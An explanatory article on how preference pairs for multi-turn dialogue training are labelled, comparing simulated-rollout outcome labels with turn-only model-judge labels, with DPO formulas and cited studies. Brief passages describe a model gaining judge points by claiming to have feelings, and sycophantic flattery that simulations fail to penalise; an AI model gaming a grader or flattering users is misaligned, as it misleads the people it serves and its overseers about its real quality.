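# Labelling conversation branches by simulated outcome or by judging the next turn

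## What does it mean to label a conversation branch?

A dialogue model is a language model trained to hold a conversation with a user, one turn at a time. Developers usually train such a model in stages. It learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to imitate example conversations, and finally to favour some replies over others, which is called preference training. In this last stage, a person or a program compares two replies to the same message and marks the better one, and training makes replies of that sort more likely.

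Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) noted in *TurnWise* that open training recipes still consist mainly of single-turn data, with one user message and one reply. In a longer conversation, a reply also affects what the user writes next and what the model has to work with afterwards, so the reply that reads better can be different from the one that leads to a better result. When they differ, whoever labels the comparison has to decide which to reward.

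### A shared prefix and two replies

A conversation prefix is all the dialogue before a given assistant turn. Two different replies to the same prefix begin two branches, and the reply where the branches first differ is the divergent turn. A preference pair consists of the prefix and the two replies, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Suppose an airline customer writes, "I need to move my flight to Friday," and the customer's account holds two bookings. Reply A assumes one of the bookings and gives full instructions for changing it. Reply B asks which booking the customer means. Suppose further that conversations after A succeed 60% of the time, in the sense that the right flight ends up on Friday, and that conversations after B succeed 70% of the time. Both percentages are inventions, chosen for illustration. They fix a true ordering against which one can check any label: B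 should be chosen, and its true margin over A is ten percentage points. (A does fairly well because the guess is often right, and because some customers notice a wrong guess and correct it.)

The two branches share their prefix word for word because, if two conversations differed from the first message onwards, judging each as a whole wouldn't show which reply led to the verdict. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, gives this reason for making its multi-turn preference pairs differ only in the last turn. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) finds a shared prefix after the conversations are finished. It aligns two runs of the same task, compares the role and the first 50 characters of each message, and builds the pair at the point where the messages stop matching.

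In a preference pair as defined above, the training text ends with the divergent turn. Later turns can serve as evidence for the label, but the model does not learn to produce them. Some other methods train on everything after the split. *BranPO* (2026), a method for agents that work through long tasks, uses whole continuations of a shared prefix as its good and bad examples.

### Writing the replies and labelling them

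Labelling replies is a separate decision from writing them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe collecting data by sampling two completions for a prompt and then labelling them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) expresses the same separation mathematically. The probability that a dataset contains reply *y* as chosen and *y′* as rejected equals the probability of generating that pair, in either order, times the probability that the labeller prefers *y*. One can therefore change how pairs are labelled without changing how they are generated.

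Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, labelled one set of reply pairs in two ways. Each pair had a reply from Gemma-2-9B and a reply from Mistral-7B. One version used a reward model, which is trained to give replies a numerical score, to choose the better reply. The other always marked the Gemma reply as chosen, because Gemma is the stronger model overall. The reward model scored the Gemma reply higher in roughly 70% of pairs, so the two versions differed on about 30% of labels. Huang and Goyal then trained a small Llama 3.2 model on each version and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. The model scored 14.2% before this training, 20.0% after training on the reward-model labels, and 10.3% after training on the fixed labels. Both versions contained the same replies, so the difference comes from the labels. With an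 older Llama 2 model the gap was much smaller, 14.1% against 13.3%.

Sometimes the two decisions are made as one. For many of its pairs, the Olmo 3 recipe takes the chosen reply from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected reply from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, and nobody compares the two texts. This shortcut is much safer when the gap between the models is so wide. It doesn't work for the flight example, where the same model could easily write both replies.

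### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to replace an older two-part procedure, which first fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward. DPO adjusts the dialogue model directly. Each reply $y$ has a score $s(y)$, which compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under a fixed reference model:

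$$s(y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prefix, $y_w$ the chosen reply ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains $N$ such pairs. The model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to reply $y$ after prefix $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually from the start of this stage. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model near that reference. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

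The score $s$ measures how far training has raised or lowered a reply's probability relative to the reference. The loss falls as the difference $d = s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies grows. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons, which assumes that every reply has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one reply to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores.

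In this formula, the label only determines which reply is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this by rewriting the loss. If we fix an order for the two replies that does not depend on the label, compute $d$ in that order, and let the label be $Y=+1$ or $Y=-1$, the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(Yd)$, so a wrong label changes only the sign of $Yd$.

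The formula does not include the size of the difference between the replies' success rates. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so $d=0$ and every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The flight pair, with success rates of 60% and 70%, would get the same weight as a pair with rates of 5% and 95%. Later the weight, $\sigma(-Yd)$, depends on how the model currently ranks the two replies. If training has moved the model to $d=2$ in B's favour, a correct label on the flight pair has a weight of 0.12 and a reversed label has a weight of 0.88. Wrong labels therefore have the most weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

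In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) objected to this equal treatment of slight and strong preferences and proposed a variant that requires a larger $d$ for stronger preferences. In an experiment on image generators in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), pairs with a large gap in score gave a stronger training signal and pairs with a small gap made the results worse, which suggests that the lost information matters.

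Collecting many labels for the same pair can recover the strength of a preference. If many people label the flight pair separately and 70% of them pick B, the loss over all those labels is lowest at $d=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, so the proportion of votes determines the size of the preference. A pair labelled only once doesn't provide this proportion, though similar pairs with the opposite label may provide some of the same information.

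### Where the label comes from

One source of labels is simulation. A program continues the conversation from each of the two replies, using a language model called a user simulator to write the customer's turns and an assistant model, the continuation policy, to write the later replies. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout. The program scores the rollouts and labels the reply whose rollouts did better as chosen. This is an outcome label. The scores estimate the reply's outcome value, which is its expected final score with that assistant and that simulated user. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) built training pairs this way. It sampled several replies at each turn, ran three rollouts for each with a look-ahead depth of at most two further turns, and ranked the replies by average score. The score combined success at the user's task, a penalty for length, and a model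 judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, so an outcome label can depend partly on a model's opinion. For the flight pair, a simpler score would be whether the right booking changed.

A model judge can also label the pair without simulation, which gives a turn-only label. The judge reads the prefix and the two divergent turns, then either picks one turn or scores both, and the higher score wins. It may be a general language model with written instructions, like the GPT-4.1 judge behind part of the Olmo 3 data, or a reward model like the one Huang and Goyal used. Either kind only has to read two short texts, while simulation requires several conversations. A judge may well pick A in the flight pair because A looks like a finished answer.

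The labels originally came from people. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each of its turns, and continued from the one they chose. They also recorded how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers used that only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the remaining comparisons as "binary and of equal weight". For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked three to five annotators to compare two versions of the last assistant turn, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". They averaged the three ratings that agreed most closely.

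Both of these human protocols yield turn-only labels. The Anthropic crowdworkers saw what followed the reply they picked only after picking it, and nobody continued the rejected branch. But human labellers can also see more of the conversation before they choose, so who labels a pair is a separate choice from how much the labeller sees. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed that annotators answer the model's clarifying question and read the reply that follows before stating a preference. Their own experiments used simulated users in place of annotators.

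### Bias and noise

All three sources make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether those mistakes are random. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement. The rest is systematic error. In labelling, random error is usually called noise, and it makes a label wrong by chance in a given sample. Systematic error is usually called bias, and it makes the measurement wrong on average, however many samples one takes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguous texts, inconsistent annotators and randomness in a model's output as common causes of noise, and a model's consistent misclassification of certain topics or styles as a common cause of bias.

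Simulating the flight pair can produce both kinds of error. With one rollout per branch, there is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that A's conversation succeeds and B's fails, which gives the wrong label even if the simulation is perfect. More rollouts reduce that risk. But if simulated customers correct wrong bookings more often than real ones would, A might succeed 75% of the time in simulation while B still succeeds 70% of the time (invented figures again). More rollouts would then make the wrong label more likely. Such bias reverses a label only when it favours the worse branch by more than the true margin. If the simulator overestimated both success rates by ten points, B would still come out ahead.

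A judge or a panel of people can fail in the same two ways, through noise or bias. A noisy judge switches between A and B when the same query is repeated, and taking the majority answer makes the label more stable. A judge biased toward complete-looking answers will keep picking A if A looks more complete, so repeating the query doesn't correct the bias.

Random and systematic errors also affect training differently. Suppose 20% of labels are reversed at random, evenly across all kinds of pair. At the start of DPO training, when every pair has the same weight, the average gradient keeps its direction but has only 60% of the strength it would have with correct labels. This slows training, though more data partly compensates. But if the errors fall mainly on pairs where one reply asks a question and the other makes an assumption, and most of those labels are wrong, the model learns to stop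 asking, and more data of the same kind reinforces this.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about human annotators under stress. If stress shifts each person's judgement independently and in no particular direction, the shifts average out over many labels. A consistent shift in one direction remains after averaging, even when the annotators never influence one another. They present no data for their hypothesis about stress, but the statistical point holds for any labeller. For example, ten judges built on the same language model may share a bias that voting will not remove.

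## What does a rollout measure?

To label the flight pair by simulation, a program appends reply A to one copy of the prefix and reply B to another. The user simulator and the continuation policy then take turns until the task is complete or they reach a turn limit. Because both models' wording varies from run to run, the program simulates each branch several times and compares the average scores.

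*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this procedure to train a model for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. At each therapist turn, a Llama 2 model wrote several candidate replies. GPT-3.5 played a patient with a smoking or weight problem and continued each branch with the therapist model for up to five messages. GPT-3.5 also scored the branches, using separate instructions. If the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.1, the corresponding replies became the chosen and rejected replies in a preference pair. The session then continued from the best reply to the next therapist turn, so one session could yield many pairs.

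The method is older than language models. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), which applies it to games, describes earlier work that compared candidate moves by continuing each one with the same base policy (whatever chooses the next action). It also describes other work that used the preferred move as a training label.

### Outcome value

The average score over rollouts is an estimate of the reply's outcome value. With $x$ for the prefix and $y$ for the reply as before, let $z$ be everything that follows the reply and $R$ the score of the complete conversation. For a continuation policy $\pi$ and a user $U$, the outcome value is the conditional expectation

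$$Q^{\pi,U}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim(\pi,U)}\big[R(x,y,z)\mid x,y\big]$$

This is the average score over all possible continuations, each weighted by how likely $\pi$ and $U$ are to produce it. A program can't list them all, so it samples $m$ of them and takes the mean:

$$\widehat{Q}_m(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R(x,y,z_j)$$

*Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) defines a good action in the same way, as the one with the highest value when a fixed policy takes all later actions. The "multiturn-aware reward" that Wu and colleagues used in CollabLLM is another instance, but it is also conditioned on the user's hidden goal.

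Fixing the goal can change the label. Suppose the customer is equally likely to mean either booking, and that reply A succeeds 90% of the time when it guesses the right one and 30% of the time when it doesn't. (These figures are also invented, but they average to the 60% assumed earlier.) Reply B succeeds 70% of the time in both cases. If the simulator's instructions name the booking that A guessed, A gets the better label, and running more rollouts won't correct this. If they name the other booking, B does. The dialogue model receives only the prefix, so the relevant value is the average over goals that fit the prefix. The program can estimate this by drawing a new goal for each rollout.

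Using one goal per pair and collecting many similar pairs does not fully solve the problem. About half of the labels would favour A and half would favour B. DPO ignores the size of each win, so the model would learn to be indifferent between them even though B's wins are larger.

### Stopping before the end

Simulating every conversation to its end takes a lot of computation, so many methods stop after a fixed look-ahead depth $k$. They then estimate a different quantity:

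$$Q_k^{\pi,U}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{R}(x,y,z_{1:k})\mid x,y\big]$$

Here $z_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ turns after the reply, and $\widehat{R}$ is a score for a conversation that may be unfinished. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), on a program that plays a computer game, states that a program can cut a rollout short only if some approximate reward is available at that point. A game may have a running score to use as that reward, but the airline's database may show no progress until the last step.

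Researchers count turns differently, so depths from different papers are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues count a user message and its reply as one turn. Baruch and colleagues count each message, so their depth of five adds three patient messages and two therapist replies. At depth zero, with a model judge scoring, the result is a turn-only label.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how the score can change with depth. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately writes code based on several assumptions, such as that common words should be removed. The other asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate code. At depth zero, a test of the code scored both replies zero, since the first had the wrong code and the second had none. Adding scores for efficiency and engagement put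 the question slightly ahead. With look-ahead, the question scored much higher, especially at depths of two and three, because by then the user had answered and the assistant had written the right code.

Ending rollouts too early is therefore likely to lower the scores of branches that ask questions. Suppose A's correct guesses lead to a changed flight within two exchanges, while B needs three because it uses the first to ask its question. After two exchanges, a database check would find that A succeeds 45% of the time (it guesses right in half of cases, and 90% of those succeed) and that B never does. Running more rollouts to the same depth would only add support for the wrong label. A judge could predict how the unfinished conversations would end, but the label would then depend on that prediction.

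### Scoring the ending

A program can check some conversation endings by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, running code against tests, or looking up which flight changed. The style of a reply doesn't affect such a check, but the result can still differ from the customer's judgment.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that gives a conversation a reward of 1 if the final state of the database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. The participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. One reason is that a customer may be content with a solution other than the expected one. Another is that the reward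 does not distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal under the airline's rules. The participants' verdicts are also imperfect, since they were acting out written instructions, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks and rewards. Even so, the disagreement is too large to treat a database check as conclusive about whether a conversation succeeded.

Counselling outcomes can't be checked against a database. Baruch and colleagues instead had their judge answer 22 questions about each session, including whether the therapist seemed to understand the patient and whether the therapist "shared its feelings with me". A model that claims to have feelings could gain points on the second question without counselling anyone better. Labels produced this way are still subject to the judge's errors, although the judge has more to read than it would for a turn-only label and can see how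 the patient responded.

These errors do more damage when they affect the two branches unequally. If a judge overrates chatty conversations and one reply tends to start them, that reply gets an undeserved advantage. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations as the participants, its average ratings on a short scale were 1.11 points higher than theirs for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the assistant again. It rated task success slightly lower than they did.

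Using one model as both user and judge may make this worse. Baruch and colleagues argue that the shared model is not the main risk in their design, because neither role changes during training, and they report a moderate correlation between the judge's scores and human assessments. But a preference shared by both roles could affect the score twice. If GPT-3.5 responds more warmly to a certain style of reply when it plays the patient, it may then score the session higher for that warmth when it acts as the judge.

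### Sharing rollouts in a tree

If every reply in a conversation gets separate rollouts, the number of simulations grows quickly. An alternative is to use one finished conversation as evidence about several replies. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built an early example for language models that debate, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of a model defended rival answers to a question about a short story, and a judge model, which could read only the passages of the story that they quoted, estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Each debate had two turns, and in each turn both sides wrote a speech without seeing the other's speech for that turn.

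For training, the researchers picked one side at random as the target. In the first turn, the target wrote two alternative speeches and its opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the debate so far. In the second turn, the target again wrote two speeches in each version. This produced four complete transcripts and three preference pairs, one from the first turn and two from the second. For each transcript, the judge gave its confidence in the target's answer. Each speech's score was the average confidence across the transcripts that contained it.

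Suppose the confidences are 0.80 and 0.50 for the two transcripts that begin with speech 1, and 0.60 and 0.55 for the two that begin with speech 2 (again invented). Speech 1 averages 0.65 and speech 2 averages 0.575, so speech 1 is chosen. Each second speech appears in only one transcript and takes that transcript's confidence as its score, so the other two pairs compare 0.80 with 0.50 and 0.60 with 0.55. The tree needs four endings, while separate rollouts would need eight to give the same amount of evidence for each speech. The drawback is that one error by the judge can affect several labels. If its confidence for the first transcript should have been 0.40, two of the three labels are reversed.

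Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference between two speeches' scores. Instead of plain chosen or rejected labels, they trained towards a target probability of $\sigma(7(C_1-C_2))$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the scores. In the example, this gives 0.63 for the first-turn pair and 0.89 for the pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.50. After one round of training, models trained on two close variants of this target won 71% and 67% of their debates against a model trained on plain labels, and a model trained on the formula above narrowly beat both.

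Doubling at every turn is practical for two turns, but for ten it would produce 1,024 transcripts. Later methods for training agents kept the averaging but controlled the branching. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses trees with shared prefixes to turn a single reward at the end of a task into comparisons between individual steps. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) applies the same averaging to a chain of three cooperating agents, giving each early action the mean reward of all the sampled branches below it. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that runs $M$ complete conversations, then picks $N$ random turns in each and samples one new continuation from each turn. This gives $M(N+1)$ endings, however long the conversations are, so four conversations with three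 branch points each give 16.

### Dependence on the continuation policy

More rollouts reduce noise, but the estimate still depends on the policy that produced them. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) derives this for models that reason in steps. As the number of rollouts grows, the estimate converges to the value under that policy. A different policy may rank the same two replies differently.

A weak continuation policy might ask which booking the customer means and then often ignore the answer. B's success rate might then fall from 70% to 45%, while A, which depends less on later turns, stays at 60%. The label would favour A because the policy failed to use the answer to a good question. A very strong continuation policy causes a different problem. It might check the booking reference before changing anything, and so rescue most of the conversations that A started badly. If A then succeeds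 88% of the time and B 90%, the order is right but the difference is only two percentage points.

Research on mathematical reasoning, where rollouts complete a partly written solution, has found both kinds of problem. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) points out that a poor policy has a success rate near zero from most starting points, so its rollouts hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones. It proposes using a separate model to complete the solutions, but warns that a very weak one would have the same problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes labels from sampled continuations as highly sensitive to the sampling policy. It also tries to correct the overestimates that arise when a model notices and repairs its own mistakes, because a wrong step gets credit if the model still reaches the right answer.

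Which model will talk to the customers partly determines whether the dependence is an error. If it's the weak one, the question wastes their time and the label favouring A is correct. The best continuation policy therefore seems to be the model the developers intend to deploy, but that model doesn't exist when they label the data, because they produce it by training on the labels.

For the same reason, labels become outdated as the model changes. A label that favoured A because the model ignored customers' answers becomes wrong once the model learns to use them. *BRACE* (2026) examines a related gap in reinforcement learning, between values under an older version of a model and values under the current one. The gap was largest near the start of a response and shrank towards the end, since an early decision leaves more steps in which the two versions can act differently. The paper covers tokens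 within a single response, but the same reasoning applies to turns in a conversation and suggests that labels on early turns become outdated first.

The remedy is to simulate again with the updated model. Baruch and colleagues generated new data with the current therapist model in each of seven rounds. Arnesen and colleagues also sampled new debates in their second round but added them to the old ones, so half of the final dataset still had scores from the model before any preference training.

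### Simulated and real users

The other half of a rollout comes from the user simulator, and its errors do not average out either. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones, gave more information at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The same assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching the user simulator from one version of Claude Sonnet to another also changed a fixed assistant's success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

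These differences in overall success affect a label only if they favour one branch. They probably do, but it is hard to predict which one. Simulated customers who readily correct a wrong guess help A, while those who patiently answer every question, where a real customer might give up, help B.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give an upper limit on the damage for a conversation of $H$ turns:

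$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

$J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the assistant's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's behaviour differs from real users' behaviour at turn $i$. The factor $H-i$ appears because an error at one turn also affects all later turns. If $\delta_i$ equals $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten, so the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

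That growth assumes a reward at every turn. When only the finished conversation gets a score, as is usual for outcome labels, the same argument gives an upper bound of $R_{\max}\sum_i\delta_i$, which grows in proportion to the length. Even then, looking further ahead reduces the error from stopping early but adds simulated messages that could be unrealistic.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small model by reinforcement learning with two different simulators. On a document-editing task, where the score measures overlap with a target text, the model scored 32.2 before training. The score fell to 26.1 after training with a simulator that had only written instructions, and rose to 34.6 with one fine-tuned on example conversations. A simulator that accepts and praises bad edits would explain the fall, because the assistant would learn that bad edits are accepted. The example conversations came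 from a larger language model playing the user, so the experiment shows that the choice of simulator affects the result, but not that the better simulator resembles people.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people's preferences. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and their own description of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one condition, it read the participant's conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them, which is closer to what happens in a rollout.

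Averaged over all participants, the twins' preferences closely matched the human ones. The strength of preference for each model, estimated from the twins' rankings, had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human estimate. For individual participants, agreement was weak as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.22 when the twins read the human conversations and 0.11 when they held their own. A tau of 0.11 means that the twin and the person put two models in the same order about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were not perfectly consistent either. The rankings implied by their numerical ratings agreed with their explicit rankings at a tau of 0.57, or about 78% of pairs.

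The aggregate result is more relevant for a developer who wants to please the average user, and it is encouraging. But it comes from 1,855 matched trials comparing the same four models, while a preference pair typically gets a handful of rollouts. The participants also compared whole models, and two replies from the same model may differ much less than replies from different models do.

The twins also had a strong position bias. When they had held their own conversations, they ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed model best in 7.2%. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise, and scoring each rollout separately avoids it.

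A bigger problem for rollouts is that the simulated conversations developed differently from the real ones. An automatic grader scored sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and agreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. Human users averaged 1.18 and the twins averaged 3.41. More sycophancy from a human user predicted more from the model in its next turn, but more from a twin predicted less. So if a branch begins with a flattering reply, the flattery may fade in the simulation when it would have escalated in a real conversation, and the label would miss the harm.

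Kirk and colleagues tested a simple, widely used kind of simulator, and they note that newer ones may do better. Better instructions alone may not be enough. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to include what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from the human ones. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation scored below the best general-purpose models.

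## What does a model judge miss when it reads only the new turn?

A judge that reads only the new turn labels a pair without continuing either branch, so it avoids the errors of simulated users. For the flight pair, the customer's next action would affect the label only if the judge anticipates it.

### How developers get a turn-only label

The most direct method is a pairwise prompt, in which a model sees both replies and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives an example for the last turn of a multi-turn dialogue. The judge is instructed to read the whole conversation, check whether each answer is accurate, clear and consistent with earlier turns and satisfies the final request, and then choose the one that "better fulfills the final turn". It is also instructed to ignore order and length, but many judges can't, so developers often run the prompt again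 with the replies swapped. If the judge picks the same reply both times, the developer labels it as chosen. Otherwise, the developer can drop the pair or record a tie.

By these criteria, A should win the flight pair. B does not satisfy the request to move the flight, and the judge has no instruction to predict what the customer would do after either reply.

A judge can also score each reply separately against a rubric. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, had their judge first decide whether a reply would satisfy the user. The judge then gave satisfying replies a 4 or a 5, and gave the rest a score from 1 to 3 depending on how serious their defects were.

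Rubric weights can decide a close comparison. *ToolTurns* (2026) weights economy of tool calls and turns at 0.20 and the handling of clarifications and corrections at 0.10. It applies these weights to whole dialogues and measures task success separately. If a developer used them on single turns, a clarifying question could lose more points for adding a turn than it gained for resolving an ambiguity.

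The third option is a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons. A developer usually can't correct one with a new instruction, so if those people saw only single turns and undervalued questions, the model will probably score questions too low as well.

### Immediate and later value

To see when such labels go wrong, we can split a reply's outcome value into two parts:

$$Q(x,y)=r(x,y)+V(x,y)$$

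The immediate quality $r$ is what the reply would achieve if the assistant gave no further help. The later value $V$ is what the rest of the conversation adds on average, for a given continuation policy and user.

Let $\Delta r=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$ and $\Delta V=V(x,A)-V(x,B)$. The true margin of A over B is $\Delta r+\Delta V$. A judge that measures immediate quality perfectly, and nothing else, follows the sign of $\Delta r$. If $\Delta r$ is positive it picks A, and this is wrong exactly when $\Delta r+\Delta V<0$, which means $\Delta V<-\Delta r$. The same argument works with the signs exchanged. The label therefore reverses the true order when

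$$\Delta r\cdot\Delta V<0\quad\text{and}\quad|\Delta V|>|\Delta r|$$

In words, the difference in later value must favour the other reply and must be larger than the difference in immediate quality.

The flight pair meets both conditions. As before, half of A's guesses are right, and A succeeds 90% of the time after a right guess and 30% after a wrong one. Suppose a right guess needs no further help, while success after a wrong one depends on the customer coming back to correct it. B achieves nothing by itself, since a question doesn't move a flight. In percentage points of success, the invented figures split like this:

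| | Immediate quality | Later value | Outcome value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (assumes a booking) | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Reply B (asks which booking) | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| A minus B | +45 | −55 | −10 |

Most real judges would give a sensible question some credit for its later value. Suppose a judge credits a share $\lambda$ of that value and scores each reply $r+\lambda V$. It then picks B only if $55\lambda>45$, which requires $\lambda$ above 0.82. A judge that credits half of the later value still mislabels this pair.

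Telling the judge to reward clarifying questions raises $\lambda$, but can raise it too far. If the customer had only one booking, A might succeed 90% of the time without further help, and B 88% of the time because a few customers give up when asked a needless question. A judge with $\lambda=1.1$ would score B at 96.8 and pick it over A. Training on many such labels would teach the model to ask clarifying questions when it already has the answer.

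### Which replies lose

The bias works against replies that achieve little immediately but improve the rest of the conversation. These include clarifying questions, checks such as asking for the booking reference before changing anything, partial answers that give one step and wait for the result, and refusals to guess. The bias favours answers that look complete but depend on an assumption, like the immediate code that a helpfulness judge preferred in the CollabLLM example.

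Zhang and colleagues speculated that language models rarely ask clarifying questions because human labelling has the same problem. An annotator who sees only the next turn can hardly tell how useful a question will be, and so may prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This finding fits the explanation, but training on example answers that contain no questions could have the same effect.

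In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice a missing clarifying question. They generated pairs of conversations about the same document and put one flaw into one turn of the worse conversation. One of the seven kinds of flaw, "no clarification", was answering an ambiguous question confidently under a single interpretation. Each of 21 judges had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. The weakest judges named "no clarification" about 15 percentage points less often than it occurred, and "evasion" (a vague or hedging answer) up to 41.6 points too often. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named every kind of flaw at a rate within two points of its true share.

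These figures count the labels judges gave to flaws, so they don't show how often a judge preferred the presumptuous answer. The judges also saw the rest of each conversation. Still, strong models can evidently recognise the mistake, while weak ones are more likely to flag hedging. Better instructions may not remove that difference. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in four ways, and none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt.

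In many pairs the bias does no harm. If a customer asks about the baggage allowance, two correct answers probably lead to the same next request, so $\Delta V$ is close to zero and the judge only has to compare the answers. When a turn, such as the last reply or an irreversible cancellation, nearly settles the outcome, immediate quality accounts for almost the whole margin. The reply that reads better may also lead to the better conversation. A comparison on mathematics, covered in a later section, favoured the judge.

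### Agreement with people

So far the judge has measured immediate quality perfectly. In practice its accuracy depends heavily on the question it has to answer.

Model judges do well at describing a reply. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied four-turn conversations in which a user challenges a model's answer. A judge recorded whether the model kept its claim, whom it treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially and what support it gave. The judge agreed with a human expert on 82.2% of labels, while two human experts agreed with each other on 77.5% of a smaller sample.

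Preferences are harder for a model to judge. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three model judges compared replies to the first message of a conversation and agreed with people about 70% of the time. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so they probably share some errors.

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared model judges' scores with ratings from the people who had held the conversations. The 90 users rated 6,474 assistant turns about travel, recipes, gifts and learning plans on a scale from 1 to 5. General-purpose judges' scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge given a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36, but reusing the user's earlier scores reached 0.33, so much of the gain may come from knowing how generously each person rates. A user's generosity matters less in a preference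 pair, where both replies go to the same user, so the low correlations may understate how well a judge can choose between two replies.

The test closest to the flight example comes from Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They recorded 200 phone-style conversations in which people booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Human raters then compared conversations about the same task and chose which agent had handled it better. Individual raters agreed with the majority of the others 84.2% of the time. The best LLM judge agreed with the raters on 64.7% of pairs, and most judges were near 50%. Always picking the shorter conversation did slightly better than the best judge, at 65.0%. All the judges were fairly small models, with at most about 30 billion parameters, so a leading model might do much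 better. But these judges did this poorly even though they read the complete conversations, including the later turns.

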